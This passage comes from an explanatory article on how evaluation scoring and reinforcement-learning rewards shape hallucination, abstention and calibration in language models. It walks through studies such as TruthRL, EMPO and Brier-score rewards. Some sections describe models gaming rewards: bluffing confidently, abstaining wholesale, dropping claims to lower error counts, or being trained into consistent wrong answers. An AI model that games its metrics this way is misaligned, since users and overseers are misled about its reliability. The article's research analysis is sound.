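Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers compare models by their benchmark scores. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as simply right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". They propose stating a penalty in the question itself, so that a model can decide whether a guess is worthwhile. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

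*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the problem. OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, but it answers nearly every question and gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

They also tested their proposal on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered either normally or with a double check, in which it answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The double check reduced errors in all four models but also eliminated some right answers, which lowered their accuracy. When the question included the scoring rule, the double check improved the score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). With no penalty, the model chose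 the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

Without the double check, all four models had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, even though each question included the scoring rules. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, so it would have done better by abstaining every time. These models were overconfident on hard factual questions, though their developers have since released newer models. Like any method based on agreement, the double check passes a wrong answer that the model gives twice.

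The experiment is good evidence that scoring rules affect which version of a model looks best, but it doesn't settle whether developers would train models differently under new rules. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two other possible causes of false answers. The first is that, according to a proof, no language model can be right on every possible input. The second is training on human ratings, because raters prefer answers that agree with them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) adds that raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones. A model trained on such ratings could learn to bluff even if every benchmark gave credit for abstaining.

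Kalai and colleagues answer the first point with a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise says "I don't know". It never hallucinates, so errors are avoidable in principle, but a program that abstains on nearly everything isn't much use. The second point is compatible with their account, since both causes could operate at once.

### Rewards for right answers only

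Reinforcement learning allows a more direct test because the score is the training signal. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. In every prompt, they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on questions with no answer, such as word problems with a key number missing.

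All four models abstained less after the training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, abstained on 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before the training and 8% after it. Across three such sets, no trained model abstained on more than 16% of the questions.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for answering "I don't know" to those. The three larger models now abstained on 70% to 99% of the unanswerable test questions. The smallest model barely improved on the mathematics questions until the share of unanswerable problems reached 30%. Accuracy on ordinary problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, but it fell by up to 10 points on one small set.

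After training only on mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct abstained on 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. It is hard to tell whether the model had learned to recognise the limits of its knowledge, as the researchers conclude, because all five of their answerable test sets were in mathematics. A model that said "I don't know" to every factual question would have scored just as well.

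The reward also gave no credit for abstaining on a problem that had an answer. It trained the models to detect faulty questions, which is different from detecting when they can't answer a sound one.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, studied questions that do have answers. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on a set of factual questions called CRAG, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. One version of the reward gave +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the case k = 1 above. These are Llama's average results, in percent, with the abstentions worked out from the other two figures:

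| Documents supplied? | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| No | Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0.0 |
| No | Three-valued reward | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |
| Yes | None | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 |
| Yes | Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Yes | Three-valued reward | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |

When the model had to answer from memory, the right-or-wrong reward made it stop abstaining. Right answers rose by 4.6 points and wrong answers by 10.2, much as the incentive argument predicts. But when the model had documents to consult, the same reward reduced wrong answers, because the model got better at finding the right ones. Right-or-wrong rewards therefore increase errors only when the model has little chance of finding the answer, which may be why they worked well enough for chess.

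### Making abstention pay

The three-valued reward affects training through the comparison of answers within each group. Suppose a group contains one right answer, two wrong ones and one "I don't know". Under the right-or-wrong reward, the abstention and the two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58. Under the three-valued reward, the abstention has an advantage of +0.30 and each wrong answer −0.90, so training makes abstention more likely on that question.

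As with the false checkmates, the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. *DEEPO* (2026) points out that right-or-wrong rewards therefore provide no signal on the hardest questions. The three-valued reward also provides no signal if every answer in the group is wrong and the model never abstains, which is likely when it consistently gives the same wrong answer.

A model that learns to abstain on some questions seems to abstain on others too. On difficult CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Wei and colleagues' model abstained 84.5% of the time and was wrong 15.5% of the time. The model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong on nearly all of them.

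Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstention, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones. If abstaining earns *a*, answering pays when 2*p* − 1 is greater than *a*, so each value sets a different threshold. The value 0.5 gives the same incentive as k = 3. These are the results for Llama on CRAG with documents:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
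| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

Raising the threshold from 50% to 75% increased abstentions by 9.7 points and reduced right answers by 6.1 points. About 63% of the answers the model gave up would therefore have been right, which is within the 50% to 75% range we would expect from a model that judges its chances well. The step from 25% to 50% fits this expectation less well, since only about 13% of the answers given up would have been right. The comparison is rough because each threshold had a separate training run.

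Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best value because it gives the highest "truthfulness" score. But that score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so it has the same 50% threshold built in. A hospital that thinks a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer the third row.

*TIAR* (2026) argues against a fixed reward for abstention and proposes one that rises to 1 when all of the model's attempts at a question fail and falls to −1 when they all succeed. Abstaining would still be worthwhile only when fewer than half of the attempts succeed, so this mainly strengthens the training signal on questions that are clearly too hard or clearly easy.

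A large penalty may work for grading a finished model, but it can also stop a model from learning during training. A model that is right 20% of the time loses 2.2 points per answer on average when k = 3, so it quickly learns to abstain. Once every answer in a group is "I don't know", all the rewards are zero and the model has no incentive to try again, even on questions it could have learned to answer. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) analyses this sort of collapse and offers it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

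### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model could instead answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, with the reward

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters use to grade predictions. A right answer given with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 at 90% confidence but only −0.01 at 10%.

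The average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals *p*, the true chance of being right, and that maximum is *p*². Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model gains nothing by choosing an answer it knows to be wrong and giving it a confidence of zero. Damani and colleagues show that some other scoring rules, such as the logarithmic one, don't have this property.

The training data was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, with some of the passages needed to answer them removed so that the model often lacked information. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

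| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The extra term barely reduced accuracy on HotpotQA and greatly improved calibration. On the other question sets, the right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse, while the new reward cut calibration error roughly in half.

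A model can have low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that answered about 62% of HotpotQA questions correctly and gave every answer 62% confidence would have almost no calibration error. The confidence scores from Damani and colleagues' model were more informative, with an AUROC of 0.69, but many wrong answers still received higher confidence than right ones. After training, about 38% of the model's HotpotQA answers were still wrong, and users have to decide which confidence levels to trust.

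### What a lower error count can hide

A model can make fewer errors because it knows more, abstains more or has stopped making a certain kind of claim. An error rate alone doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

Wei and colleagues' figures partly separate the effect of more abstentions from that of more right answers. Without documents, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's wrong answers by 32.6 points. Abstentions rose by 33.7 points and right answers fell by 1.1, so the whole improvement came from abstention. With documents, wrong answers fell by 35.3 points, while abstentions rose by 28.6 and right answers by 6.7. Qwen's right answers fell further without documents, from 22.7% to 18.6%, and it abstained on 68.5% of the questions after training.

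A model can answer more questions correctly without knowing more. If it stops abstaining, it will get some of its guesses right, and if it is given documents, it may just have learned to read them better.

The most extreme case in the same study is a Llama model that had learned by supervised fine-tuning to say "I don't know" to questions it couldn't answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was wrong only 6.4% of the time, down from 16.3% before the fine-tuning. But it abstained on 91.3% of the problems and got only 2.4% right, down from 83.0%. The three-valued reward produced 12.7% wrong answers and 84.6% right ones, a plainly better result despite the higher error rate.

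Kshirsagar's chess model may be an example of the third outcome, if it simply stopped writing "checkmate". A model writing biographies could similarly leave out every date. Its remaining claims might be no more reliable, and the reader would lose the correct dates along with the false ones.

### Checking long answers against sources

This kind of omission is easy in long answers, which can't be checked against a single entry in an answer key. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes precision, the share of an answer's claims that are true, from recall, the share of the relevant true facts that the answer includes. Suppose there are 20 relevant facts for a biography. An answer with 10 claims, 7 of them true, has a precision of 70% and a recall of 35%. If training cuts the answer to 3 claims, all true, precision rises to 100% but recall falls to 15%.

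One type of reward splits the answer into claims, looks for evidence on each and counts the claims that the evidence supports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that optimising for factuality alone can have unintended results, and that one popular checking method takes several minutes per answer. According to *Only Say What You Know* (2026), this type of reward also includes terms for detail and relevance, to stop the model from learning to write very short answers.

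*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler rule. A program retrieves documents related to the answer, and a language model checks whether they contradict it. The reward is 1 if the model finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise, so "I don't know" also receives a reward of 1.

Like the gate in the chess reward, this all-or-nothing rule favours answers with fewer claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of passing, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time. A false claim also passes if none of the retrieved documents contradicts it, a problem that a chess program avoids because the rules settle every case.

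Most of these rewards check only the final answer. *KnowRL* (2025) also breaks the model's written reasoning into individual facts and checks each one against a knowledge base, which the chess reward did not do.

### Semantic entropy as a reward

Some researchers have tried to do without an answer key. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) introduces EMPO, a method that trains a model to lower its own semantic entropy. Each sampled answer earns a reward equal to the share of samples with the same meaning. The reasoning is that low semantic entropy tends to go with accuracy, so making a model more consistent should make it more accurate.

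The reward depends only on agreement, so training can reinforce a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers the Sotorasib question ten times, giving the wrong answer, G12D, six times and the right answer, G12C, four times. Each wrong answer receives a reward of 0.6 and each right answer 0.4. The mean reward is 0.52, so under GRPO's formula the wrong answers have an advantage of +0.82 and the right ones −1.22. Training therefore makes G12D more common, which increases its reward next time. If this continues, the model will answer G12D every time, and its semantic entropy will fall from 0.67 to zero.

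The training would then have turned an arbitrary error into a consistent one, which semantic entropy does not detect. The model would look more reliable by this measure without having learned anything about the drug.

EMPO favours the model's most common answer, so it should help where that answer is usually right, as it may be in the reasoning problems EMPO was designed for. It is riskier on obscure facts. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), EMPO skips questions with very low or very high semantic entropy, to discourage the model from exploiting the reward. This excludes questions with widely scattered answers, but questions on which the answers split six to four in favour of a wrong one could easily remain.

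Rewarding correct answers may have a milder form of the same effect. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that after GRPO training, Llama 3.1 8B gave higher probabilities to its own responses, including incorrect ones. If this also makes its answers agree more in meaning, semantic entropy will detect a smaller share of the model's errors than before training.

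*Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) avoids the problem by rewarding agreement only when the answer is right. A right answer loses reward for every other sample that disagrees with it, and a wrong answer loses reward for every other sample that agrees with it. The model should then give consistent answers to questions it gets right and varied answers to questions it gets wrong, which would make semantic entropy a better detector. The method needs an answer key only during training.
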